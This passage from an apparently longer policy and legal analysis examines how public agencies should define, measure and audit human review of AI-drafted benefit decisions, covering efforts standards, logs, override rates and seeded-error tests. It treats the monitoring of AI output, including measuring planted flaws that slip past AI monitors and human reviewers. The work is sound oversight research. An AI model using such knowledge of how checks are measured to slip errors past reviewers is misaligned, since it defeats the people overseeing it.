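Their conclusion is fairly close to a duty of effort. They think that if awareness is not enough, providers and deployers must adopt "proportionate and evidence-based" measures that reflect current research.

The two readings are compatible if "effective" describes the oversight arrangement as a whole rather than each decision. An agency whose reviewers catch 90% of errors would then have effective oversight even though some wrong decisions still go out, while one whose reviewers catch almost nothing would not, however much training they have had. On this reading, which no court has tested, the agency must have checks that work but need only make an effort to catch any particular error. An efforts clause would then be compatible with Article 14, but only if the agency also finds out whether its checks work.

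### The aim of the check

In September 2025, the State of Oregon told its agencies that a person must review AI-generated content before the agency uses it. An official who read a draft and noticed nothing would have complied, because the instruction required a review without stating its purpose.

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (16 June 2026) is more demanding. A responsible person must confirm that the facts are right, the output suits its purpose, and it is "something they are willing to stand behind". Before releasing it, the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me", and be comfortable with that.

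This wording gives reviewers a personal reason to look carefully, and anyone can understand it without legal advice. But it works better as a reminder of responsibility than as a measure of checking, because willingness to stand behind a draft depends on confidence, and automation bias makes people confident in wrong answers. The clinicians in the knee experiment who denied that the AI had misled them would presumably have stood behind their diagnoses. The amount of checking would also depend on the reviewer's temperament, since an anxious official might recheck everything before signing and a careless one might sign without looking.

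For the benefits agency, a better aim than "finding errors" is a decision that is correct on the evidence the agency holds or can readily obtain. This aim covers false statements, omissions such as an ignored medical report, and errors that reviewers add. If the aim were to find errors, officials would get credit for every change they made, including bad ones.

The official should also base the decision on the evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier point to a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A decision can count as automated under the GDPR if it was decisively based on an automated result, even if a person could have decided differently. They conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still make automated decisions under data protection law.

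### The compulsory steps

Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), accepts in a non-binding guide to Article 14 that involving a person in every decision is often impossible or undesirable. But for high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect, "even if the volume of actions is high". It is wary of letting the system act first and having a person correct it later, because the effect on someone's rights may be hard to reverse.

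One of AESIA's examples closely resembles the invented benefits agency. A system proposes how much aid a family should receive, and a public official must validate the amount using the family's economic and social information. This requirement is stricter on coverage than Oregon's test and specifies the evidence the official must use, but not how closely the official must study it.

Oregon describes in more detail how thorough a check should be, at least for low-risk internal work. A reviewer scans the output and verifies the facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates, amounts, citations and conclusions. For repetitive tasks such as reading text from scanned documents, checking a sample may be enough. An agency can often rely on an existing approval, such as signing a document or closing a ticket, instead of keeping a new log.

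These allowances are sensible for an internal memo, but a benefits agency should be careful with them. Scanning payslips is low-risk work, yet if a scanner misreads £1,100 as £1,700, a claimant may lose a month's rent. If the agency checks only a sample of scanned payslips, someone still has to compare the original payslip with the income in the draft decision. Oregon requires more for uses that affect people's rights, although it has not finished specifying what.

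A compulsory step should be one the agency can always carry out, and it should produce a record that the official could not easily create without doing the step. A box marked "I have checked the income" is inadequate because an official can tick it without checking anything. Instead, the official could have to enter the income from the payslip before the screen shows the system's figure. The software can then compare the two figures, and the official has done a real check without deciding the whole claim again.

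The list should also be short. A step that takes one minute adds 167 hours a week across 10,000 drafts, and a long list encourages officials to treat it as the whole job. Four steps would cover most of what the agency can guarantee:

- an official opens the file before the decision goes out;
- the official enters the income from its source;
- before refusing or reducing a benefit, the official reads all the evidence that the claimant sent;
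- the agency sends only the version that the official approved.

### The effort beyond those steps and its yardstick

The drafter then has to choose an efforts standard for everything not on the list. On the usual English reading, "reasonable efforts" requires taking one reasonable course of action and "best efforts" requires taking all of them. Most American courts do not draw this distinction, and international usage differs again. Trans-Lex defines best efforts as what one can expect from "a reasonable party of the same kind in the same circumstances", which many English lawyers would call reasonable efforts. An agency should therefore write out what its chosen phrase requires.

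"A party of the same kind" also needs a definition. Fontaine expects more from a specialised firm that a client chose for its expertise, and Trans-Lex holds professionals to the standards of their profession. On that basis, the agency's officials should meet the standard expected of people who know benefits law, even if the agency has staffed the review team with temporary clerks.

Comparing an agency with similar ones is a weak test because they may all check badly. Fontaine discusses this problem for goods and services, whose quality under the model rules must be "reasonable and not less than average in the circumstances". For example, if a company in a country with mediocre cooking orders a banquet from a renowned Paris restaurant, a meal that is merely average for the customer's country would not meet the standard. The word "reasonable" also allows a judge to demand more where the average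 is very poor. An oversight duty could use both tests, so that an agency could not defend ten-second approvals by showing that similar agencies do the same.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the AI Act refer to the state of research on how people work with AI, so that the duty becomes stricter as knowledge improves. They suggest that a standard could include a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. This would stop an agency from relying for ten years on a training course that experiments had shown to be useless. But the research on some remedies, such as explanations, is contradictory, and a manager can probably find a study to support whatever the office already does. Referring to the state of research is therefore better as a duty to update the checks than as the only test of whether they are adequate.

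The most natural comparison for a claimant is the decision they would have received without AI. The standard could be an experienced official who has to decide the claim without the draft and wants to get it right. As a minimum, the agency could also require that the share of wrong decisions be no higher than before it introduced the system. It would need to measure that share before the system starts, because the figure is not easy to reconstruct afterwards.

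### Who owes the duty

Oregon's phrase "it's on me" places responsibility on the reviewer. The State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026) also makes agencies accountable for how their employees use AI at work, but it is easy to blame a reviewer who has promised to take responsibility.

The agency should owe the main duty, since the reviewing official does not choose the system, the caseload or the staffing. The official should owe the agency a narrower duty to carry out the steps honestly, use the time available for checking, and report when that time is too short. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a guide for American benefits agencies, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) add that an agency should make clear how much power the official has. Some officials can overrule the system completely, while others can adjust its result only within a margin. An official who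 can change an award by at most 10% should not be responsible for a claim that was wrongly refused.

Laux and Ruschemeier observe that the provider and the deployer control different causes of missed errors. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and the working environment. The AI Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties, but Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read the deployer's duty to give reviewers "necessary support" as covering the causes the deployer controls.

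An agency can address those causes in its own policy without waiting for a court to agree, and use the purchase contract for the rest. The contract could require the provider to link each figure to its source document and to give notice before changing the model. The provider can control both, so the contract should require them outright, not just "reasonable efforts" to do them.

### When a draft must not go out

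An oversight duty needs a rule for what happens to a draft decision when checking ends without an answer. An agency that stops checking still has the draft, and the easiest thing to do is send it. In a contract dispute, by contrast, a developer that has exhausted its efforts to get planning permission usually ends up without it.

The safest rule lets an official stop checking once the compulsory steps are complete, the agency has made the required further effort, and no discrepancy remains. Otherwise the agency must withhold the draft, and an official must decide the claim without it. The rule needs a deadline, because a withheld award can harm a claimant as much as a wrong refusal. If only the amount is in doubt, the agency could pay the undisputed part while it resolves the rest.

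The duty should also specify when to stop using the system. The State of Oregon's *Higher-risk use cases requirements* (2026), which are still partly in development, will probably require pass/fail tests before an agency starts using a higher-risk system. Agencies would also need criteria for withdrawing it and a list of changes that require new tests.

For example, suppose the benefits agency has its best officials redo 300 randomly chosen decisions each week, and it must suspend the system if they find four or more wrong. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors, about 0.2% of the decisions that go out are wrong, and random variation would trigger a suspension about once every six years. If reviewers stopped catching anything, 2% would be wrong, and each week's sample would have about an 85% chance of triggering a suspension. These figures assume that the officials who redo the decisions find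 every error.

### Whether a small budget excuses thin review

If the agency has too few reviewers to do all this, it may argue that it did what it could afford. The argument has some legal support. Regulators already consider an employer's size and resources when they assess its steps against harassment. Fontaine's model rule compares a party with a reasonable person "under similar circumstances", and a shortage of money is arguably one of those circumstances. Unlike a company, a public agency cannot raise its prices or turn claimants away. Parliament sets its budget, and a recession could double the number of claims within months.

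But the agency chose to produce drafts faster than its staff could check them. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out that agencies often adopt AI to handle large numbers of decisions, and argue that agencies must provide enough people, time and money to oversee them. Suppose deciding every claim by hand took officials 15,000 hours a week, at 90 minutes per claim, and fully checking the AI drafts takes 5,000. If the agency cuts its staff until only 833 hours remain, it has caused the shortage itself and should not be able to use it as an excuse.

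A sudden rise in claims could justify postponing optional checks for a limited period, because the agency did not choose how many people would apply. A named senior official would have to approve the postponement, and the agency would have to publish the decision. The rise does not justify skipping the compulsory steps, because the agency still decides how many AI drafts to send.

The strongest reply is that claimants would wait longer, even though most of their drafts are correct. That delay is a good reason to keep the compulsory steps quick, but a weaker reason to drop them, since the agency would be shortening the queue by sending some people wrong refusals. A budget can reasonably affect how many drafts the agency sends in a week and which further checks it does, but it should not affect whether anyone opens the file.

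### Whether review duties protect bad systems

The discussion so far has assumed that a duty to review AI output is worth having, which Green (2022) doubts. Green's study of 41 policy documents, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which Sterz and colleagues cite, argues that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies require. As a result, it argues, the policies make faulty systems look safe, and governments adopt tools they would otherwise have had to improve or reject.

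Green also argues that review duties shift blame onto frontline staff. Detroit police wrongfully arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Green's view, the chief and the companies were more responsible than the officers, because they had chosen to use the system.

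His other main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Green finds this circular, because a judge has no reason to look at a score that never changes a sentence, and if the score does change sentences, the judge's discretion has not removed the concern about its errors.

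He accepts that better design could improve human review, for instance by asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the system's suggestion. But he thinks perfect review would make an unjust system harder to oppose.

Green would require an agency to explain in writing, before it uses an algorithm, why the algorithm suits the decision, considering how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was. If the agency proposed human review, it would need evidence that the review works, from experiments first with members of the public and then with the officials who would do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the system, and monitoring would continue afterwards. His model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts,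 where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

The objection about blame is persuasive and is a strong reason to place the main duty on the agency. The claim that people cannot do the checking is too broad for benefits decisions. An official can look up what a claimant earned, whereas much of Green's evidence concerns risk scores, which predict things a judge cannot look up, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Also, in the knee experiment, clinicians working with the AI made far fewer mistakes than the AI alone.

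Approval in advance has limits too. A provider can change the model a month after the vote, so officials still need an oversight duty that covers each new draft. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also doubt that a standard 30-day comment period is long enough for the public to assess a system that took years to develop. They cite Green's work and agree that the best protection is to avoid AI where it is unsuitable. They write that human oversight is "not a panacea" but still require it where AI is suitable.

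The agency can combine the two approaches by requiring proof that the check works before it uses the system for real decisions. Its own officials would check test drafts containing known errors, and the agency could not use the system unless they caught a required share. AESIA recommends a similar "forced error" exercise for training and testing, but only in test environments, because an error planted in live work could end up in a real decision. If the officials fail, the agency would have to improve the system or the check, or decide the claims without AI.

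### Three clauses for the benefits agency

All three versions would begin with the same absolute duties:

> 1. The agency must not send a decision drafted by the system until an official has opened the claimant's file, entered the income from its source before seeing the system's figure, and approved the version to be sent.
> 2. Before the agency refuses or reduces a benefit, the official must also read all the evidence the claimant supplied.
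> 3. If an official cannot complete these steps or resolve a discrepancy, the agency must withhold the draft, and an official must decide the claim without it within ten working days.
> 4. A staff shortage does not excuse a breach of paragraphs 1 to 3.

The efforts standard comes next. Suppose a draft refuses a claim because the claimant earned £1,260 last month and the limit is £1,200. The payslip also shows £1,260, so the compulsory comparison reveals no error. But the rules use average income over three months, and last month included £150 of unusual overtime.

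A clause based on reasonable efforts could read:

> The agency must make reasonable efforts to ensure that each decision is correct on the evidence. After the compulsory steps, the official must carry out at least one further check suited to the system's known errors, and follow up any discrepancy.

The official might compare the draft with the rules on income, notice the three-month average, and find the mistake. Or the official might choose to check the claimant's savings, find them correct, and approve the refusal. Either choice would comply with the clause. The clause takes little effort to follow, but its value depends on whether the agency knows which errors its system tends to make.

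A clause based on all reasonable efforts would remove that choice:

> The agency must take all reasonable steps to ensure that each decision is correct on the evidence. A step is reasonable unless its cost and delay are out of proportion to the harm it is likely to prevent. The agency must count harm to the claimant, and must not count money it would save through a wrong refusal.

The official would now check the savings and income rules, and look up the two earlier months in the tax records. These checks take a few minutes, and a wrongful refusal could cost the claimant months of income. For an award with simple facts, the same clause might require little beyond the compulsory steps. Officials would need guidance on which checks are proportionate for each type of claim, or they would have to work this out for every draft.

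A clause based on best efforts would be the most demanding:

> The agency must use its best efforts to ensure that each decision is correct on the evidence. It must do everything that an experienced official who wanted the right decision and had enough time would reasonably do. It must employ enough officials to do this.

The official would do all the earlier checks and also phone the claimant to ask whether last month was typical. The claimant might say that their employer has since cut their hours, which none of the records show yet. If a refusal depends on a disability assessment, a second official would probably decide the claim from the file without seeing the draft. These checks would require most of the work the system was supposed to save, so the agency might reasonably use AI drafts only for awards and decide possible refusals by hand.

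## Judging whether the duty was met

An auditor, ombudsman or court usually starts from a decision that went wrong. In the hypothetical benefits agency, officials who spend 30 minutes checking each draft still let 20 wrong decisions through every week, or about 1,000 a year. Anyone who looks for a wrong decision there will find one, however good the checking is.

### What one wrong decision proves

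If the officials spent only 5 minutes on each draft, 120 wrong decisions would go out each week. A decision picked at random would be six times as likely to be wrong as under the longer check, so an auditor who picks one and finds an error has some evidence that the officials used the shorter check. An ombudsman who waits for complaints has much weaker evidence, because claimants mostly complain about wrong decisions, and the office would produce plenty of those under either check.

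Twenty wrong decisions with the same cause are better evidence of inadequate oversight than one wrong decision. If they all misapply the same rule about income, the agency had many chances to notice the mistake. A correct decision is weak evidence that the agency checked properly, since an official who approves everything unread is right 98% of the time.

If the agency has an absolute duty to have an official open every file, one unopened file proves a breach, even if the decision was correct. For the duty of effort, the judge needs evidence of what officials did.

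### Sign-offs and time per case

A sign-off does not prove that anyone checked the output. For *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO, a UK regulator, asked employers how they used automated recruitment tools. Most said that the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at candidates' scores and selected people manually. But the ICO found that many of the decisions were in practice solely automated, and that employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores.

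In the ICO's case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as rubber-stamped, although the same manager considers other candidates properly. An auditor of a benefits agency should therefore examine refusals separately from awards.

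Regulators can also judge a practice over several years. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for deactivating drivers' accounts without properly informing them or providing adequate human review. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, which covered 2018 to 2022. Uber said it would appeal.

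Time per case is most useful as evidence when it is very short. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that officers approved the output of AI targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, mainly checking a demographic characteristic. Nobody can examine a system's reasoning in that time. A long recorded time proves less, because a file can be open while nobody is reading it, and the experts in the knee experiment were faster and more accurate than the non-specialists.

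Payroll records are harder to inflate than screen time. An agency that claims 30 minutes of review for each of 10,000 drafts a week needs 5,000 reviewer hours. If it paid its reviewers for only 1,700 hours, the average review lasted at most about 10 minutes. An auditor can calculate this before opening any files. The average may still include refusals that were reviewed for only 30 seconds each, so the auditor also needs to see the shortest reviews.

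### What a log can establish

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so a log will usually exist. But the log may not show whether oversight was adequate, as Janssen (2026) explains in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*. A bare log records that an action took place, when it did, and whether the system permitted it. To have been able to intervene, a person needed the authority to do so and enough time before the decision took effect, and nobody can work out those facts later from a log that omits them.

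If the agency's log records only that an official approved a refusal at 10:42, it doesn't show whether the official read the file carefully or at all. A better record would include when the official opened the payslip, what income they entered, when the system's figure appeared, and whether they had the power to change the result. It would also identify the version they approved because, as Hopkins points out with the Florida filing, a reviewer can correct one draft while another is sent out.

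Janssen's argument rests on logic. He has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer the same questions from records that differ in detail, but he has not reported results. He also accepts that a detailed record may be incomplete, selective or false.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) states that Article 12 of the AI Act requires logging but does not require safeguards that would reveal later changes to the logs. It treats a record that someone could have altered as no evidence at all. This goes too far, since courts regularly weigh documents that someone could have changed. But an agency whose managers can edit the log should expect scepticism, particularly if the entries appeared after the complaint.

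The log may also have been deleted, since the AI Act requires it to be kept for only six months. A claimant who goes through an internal review before approaching an ombudsman can easily take longer. The agency should keep its records for as long as someone can still challenge the decision. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes a tool for finding gaps in compliance with the Act, flags logs that omit the operator's identity or the version of the system. Without those details, an auditor cannot tell whether a run of errors came from one official or one software update.

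### How override rates mislead

Officials can override as many drafts as there are errors and still miss most of the errors. Suppose 200 of the week's 10,000 drafts are wrong and officials override 200 drafts, but only 80 of those overrides correct real errors. The officials have then missed 120 errors, for a detection rate of 40%, and overturned 120 correct drafts. If each of those correct drafts became a wrong decision, the agency sent 240 wrong decisions, 40 more than if nobody had reviewed anything.

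| What officials did | Overrides | Errors caught | Correct drafts overturned | Wrong decisions sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Overrode seldom, always rightly | 80 | 80 | 0 | 120 |
| Overrode often, mostly wrongly | 200 | 80 | 120 | 240 |
| Overrode often, mostly rightly | 200 | 180 | 20 | 40 |

A manager who knew only the number of overrides could not tell the worst of these offices from the best.

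The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses a real example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this may reflect trust in the tool, but thinks it raises doubts about whether officers judged independently. How to interpret the 95% figure depends on how often VioGén was wrong. The officers could have caught every error if it was wrong 5% of the time, but they missed at least three quarters of its errors if it was wrong 20% of the time.

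The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) similarly warns that a very low override rate may mean that the system is excellent or that people rely on it too much. A high rate could come from a poor system, inadequate training or a confusing screen. Managers can also distort the rate. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's employment services sorted job seekers into categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were allowed to override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

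*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for using AI in software security, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. This holds only over a long enough period. An official who fully checks 75 drafts a week, catches 90% of the errors and never spoils a correct draft would override nothing in about one week out of four. Over 20 weeks, the same official should override about 27 drafts, so zero overrides would be strong evidence that the official was not reviewing.

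The remedy is to find out which overrides and approvals were right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a documented reason for agreeing with the system as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Suppose the agency's best officials redo all 200 overridden claims and 300 of the 9,800 approved ones. They confirm 80 of the overrides and find four errors among the approvals. At that rate, the approved claims contain about 130 missed errors, which puts the detection rate at 38%. With only four errors to extrapolate from, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, so after 250 hours of work the auditor still wouldn't know whether the check was poor or very poor.

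### Measuring detection with seeded errors

A seeded error is a mistake that the agency plants among real drafts. A random sample contains too few errors, but the agency can plant as many as it needs and knows where they are.

If officials catch 35 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 81%. An agency that had promised a rate of 80% could still blame bad luck. If officials caught 140 of 200, the interval would be about 63% to 76%, which excludes 80%, so the agency could no longer blame bad luck. Results for one person are much less certain. An official who catches three out of five has an interval of 23% to 88%, which is too wide to justify disciplining anyone.

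Many airports use this method. Their X-ray machines project pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto scans of real baggage and record whether the security officer notices. Under EU rules, an officer whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to screening. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) examined such images from an airport where officers caught 88% of them on average. The researchers asked 51 officers to rate 600 images, and adjusted the results because they had deliberately included extra images that officers had missed. About 34% of the images had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. When the threat appeared among loose items in a tray, the share was 65%.

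Planted errors that are too easy to catch inflate the result. If 17 of the agency's 50 planted errors were so crude that everyone caught them, officials caught only 18 of the other 33, or 55%. An agency can reduce this problem by planting copies of mistakes its system has made, but it will then learn nothing about kinds of error it has never discovered.

The number of planted errors also matters. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect fewer targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. A test in which half the drafts are wrong will therefore overstate how many errors reviewers catch in their normal work. Adding 50 planted errors to a normal week raises the share of wrong drafts only from 2% to about 2.5%, so the job hardly changes. Officials who know about the planted errors may still be more alert, as the airports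 intend, but the measured detection rate then applies only while the planting continues.

An auditor should also find out where in the process the agency planted the errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers measure how many planted flaws get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. A benefits agency that uses software to choose drafts for review needs the same measure. If it plants 50 errors, the software flags 30 of them, and officials catch 27 of those, then the officials have caught 90% of the errors sent to them, but the whole process has caught 54%.

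*Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds matched items without flaws, which would expose officials who catch seeded errors by rejecting nearly everything. The agency must also intercept every planted draft, or the ones officials miss will go to claimants as real decisions.

### Checklists or measured effectiveness

An auditor can check whether an agency has the right oversight arrangements or measure whether they work. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance testing under Article 14 of the AI Act to fall between the two.

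An auditor might use a checklist to ask whether reviewers have heard about automation bias and had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. The auditor can answer such questions quickly and in the same way for every organisation. But an agency could tick every box while its reviewers catch almost none of the AI's errors. Langer and colleagues also see no natural end to the list, which could include each reviewer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. It is unclear how often an organisation should repeat the checklist.

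An organisation could measure oversight by watching reviewers at work for a set period to see whether they notice errors, step in when necessary and override the right outputs. It could also compare different screens or working conditions. This produces direct evidence, but it takes time and people who know how to run experiments. The results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and the organisation may have to repeat the study when the system or the staff change. Some requirements are hard to measure because people disagree about what a fair outcome is.

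Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by adding an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. For a large agency, waiting for an unclear result seems wrong, because a well-documented but ineffective office would clearly pass the checklist. The agency can also run a seeded-error test far more easily than most organisations because it makes thousands of similar decisions. An employer that hires three people a year cannot run such a test, and a checklist may be the best evidence it can offer.

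### What the EDPS asks an institution to show

The EDPS's 2025 report discusses practical measures and offers no legal interpretation. It recommends regular external audits that cover people as well as software. Auditors would examine how uncritically reviewers follow the system, whether they form their own view before seeing its output, whether the screen helps them notice problems, and whether the organisation welcomes disagreement.

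The report says that an office making many decisions may have to review only a sample, but that this review usually happens after the decisions have taken effect. The EDPS wants samples that represent different groups, closer scrutiny of risky or uncertain cases, and openness about the method.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* turns this into items that an EU institution can use to assess itself. Among other things, the institution should be able to show:

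- error-detection rates and override frequency, which it reports to management;
- a maximum workload per shift, with no other tasks during review;
- independent review by more than one person for decisions with legal effects;
- periodic tests of how reviewers decide without the system;
- planted anomalies, with the accuracy and speed of the response;
- an analysis of underlying causes after each failure.

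The EDPS says the checklist is not a formal compliance test, so an agency that misses an item has not necessarily broken the law. The checklist is still more useful than a list of abilities, because several items require a measurement. An agency that tracks its detection rate and its overrides would notice the office where 120 of 200 overrides were mistakes.

Other items are easy to satisfy on paper. For example, a maximum workload of 400 drafts a day would meet the requirement to set a maximum. The checklist also suggests sampling a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%. That would be 1,000 logs a week at the benefits agency, far more than it needs to estimate an overall error rate, but only five at an office that makes 50 decisions a week, which is far too few. An auditor should check how many cases were sampled and whether someone redid them from the original evidence.

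DLA Piper would add the outcomes of appeals to the evidence. If claimants repeatedly win appeals on the same point, the agency has had a strong warning and should have acted on it. A low number of appeals is only weak evidence that decisions were correct, because many claimants never challenge a refusal and hardly anyone appeals against being paid too much.

### Hindsight and the burden of proof

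Hindsight can distort a judgement in either direction. A judge who knows the refusal was wrong will find the mistake easy to see, while the agency can make its reasons look better afterwards. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, an organisation could justify almost any oversight arrangement in retrospect as the "best possible" one.

Records made before the failure help with both problems. If the agency wrote down how much checking it chose, what error rate it expected and why it rejected a deeper check, a court can judge those reasons on the information available at the time. An agency that explains its sample size only after a complaint deserves less trust.

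The court or auditor could also test how visible the error was. The disputed draft could be mixed with 20 others and given to officials who do not know which one is wrong, with the same time and screen that the original reviewer had. If most of them spot the error, the original reviewer probably did too little. If almost nobody does, the reviewer has a good defence, though the agency may still be at fault for the time or screen it provided.

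The person who alleges a breach in a civil claim usually has to prove it, which is hard for a claimant who has never seen the logs. Bauer notes that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have adjusted civil procedure to deal with problems of evidence about AI, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025 and has no successor planned. Data protection law is more helpful because the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. That puts pressure on the agency when a regulator investigates, but does not guarantee a claimant damages.

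Whoever drafts the oversight duty can improve on this. For the compulsory steps, the rule could treat any unrecorded step as not done, since the agency controls the software that creates the record. For the duty of effort, the rule could require the agency to show what it did. If the claimant or auditor then named a further check, the agency would have to explain why that check was unreasonable. British employers already bear a similar burden when they defend a harassment claim on the ground that they took all reasonable steps to prevent it.

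### Whether the reviewer or the agency is to blame

Blame tends to fall on the reviewer, whose name is on the approval. The EDPS compares this with the label "pilot error", which can hide poor training, bad procedures and badly designed controls. It wants investigators to look for the causes of a failure throughout the organisation rather than scapegoat reviewers.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clear example of how incentives can weaken human oversight. From 2016 to 2019, the system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and produced debt notices when the two differed. Employees formally had to review the notices and had the power to stop wrong ones, but many processed them without a proper check. Their managers gave them reasons not to stop notices, including internal targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

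*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) helps divide responsibility by identifying what determines whether a reviewer catches an error: how detectable the error is, how capable the reviewer is, and whether the available intervention works. In a benefits office, the provider and the agency control most of these factors, while the reviewing official mainly controls how carefully they use the time they have.

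Comparing colleagues helps separate these causes. If everyone in the office approves refusals in two minutes, the workload or the instructions are the likely cause. An official who takes two minutes while colleagues with the same caseload take twenty should have to explain the difference. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* says that an operator without the necessary competence, information and time should not count as oversight at all. On that view, an agency that sets an impossible quota cannot blame its reviewers, because it never provided a real review.

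The agency should be responsible to the claimant in either case. It can discipline an official who falsely recorded reading a medical report, but the claimant did not choose that official and could not supervise them. The Dutch regulator likewise fined Uber rather than the staff who handled the drivers' accounts.

### A refusal approved in two minutes

Suppose the agency's system drafts a refusal because a claimant has savings of £18,000 and the limit is £16,000. The file has three pages: a form, a payslip and a bank statement. The statement includes a £7,000 payment from an insurer three months earlier. The agency's rules ignore injury compensation for one year, so only £11,000 should count, and the refusal is wrong.

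The log shows that the official opened the file, entered the correct income from the payslip, compared the savings with the total on the bank statement, and approved the draft after two minutes. The official could just about have read three pages in that time, so we will assume that they did and that they completed the compulsory steps. If the file had contained 40 pages, two minutes would have left three seconds for each. The agency would then have breached its absolute duty to have all the evidence read before a refusal, whichever efforts standard applied.

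**Reasonable efforts.** The agency probably complied. Its clause requires at least one further check suited to the system's known errors, and the official compared the savings total, which was a sensible choice if the system's usual mistake is to misread amounts. The verdict would change if earlier appeals or seeded errors had shown that the system often overlooks exempt compensation, because comparing totals cannot expose that error. It would also change if the claimant had written on the form that the money came from an injury claim, because the draft would then conflict with the evidence, and the clause requires the official to follow up any discrepancy.

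The agency breached the **all reasonable efforts** standard. The statement showed a large recent payment from an insurer, and looking up the rule and contacting the claimant might have taken ten minutes, which costs £5 at £30 an hour. If a wrongful refusal costs a claimant £2,400, the check is worth making whenever it has more than a 1 in 480 chance of preventing one. With a payment like this, the chance is surely higher than that.

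The verdict could change if the statement had shown only a balance and there had been no other sign of compensation. The agency would then need to know how often refusals over savings involve exempt money. If its own samples showed a rate well below 1 in 480, it could reasonably decide not to ask every claimant where their savings came from. It would struggle to defend that decision if it had never checked the rate.

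The agency breached the best efforts standard more clearly, and would probably have done so even without the visible payment. An experienced official who wanted the right decision and had enough time would have asked about the savings before refusing the claim. The agency would have a defence if an official had phoned the claimant and been told that the whole sum was ordinary savings, provided nothing in the file contradicted this.

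The clause also requires the agency to employ enough officials. If each official had to finish 180 drafts in a working day of seven and a half hours, they had two and a half minutes for each, and the agency breached the staffing requirement regardless of how this claim was handled. If the official had 30 minutes available and used two, the staffing may have been adequate. The agency would still owe the claimant a correct decision and have to answer to them for the poor check, but it could then ask the official why they didn't use the time available.
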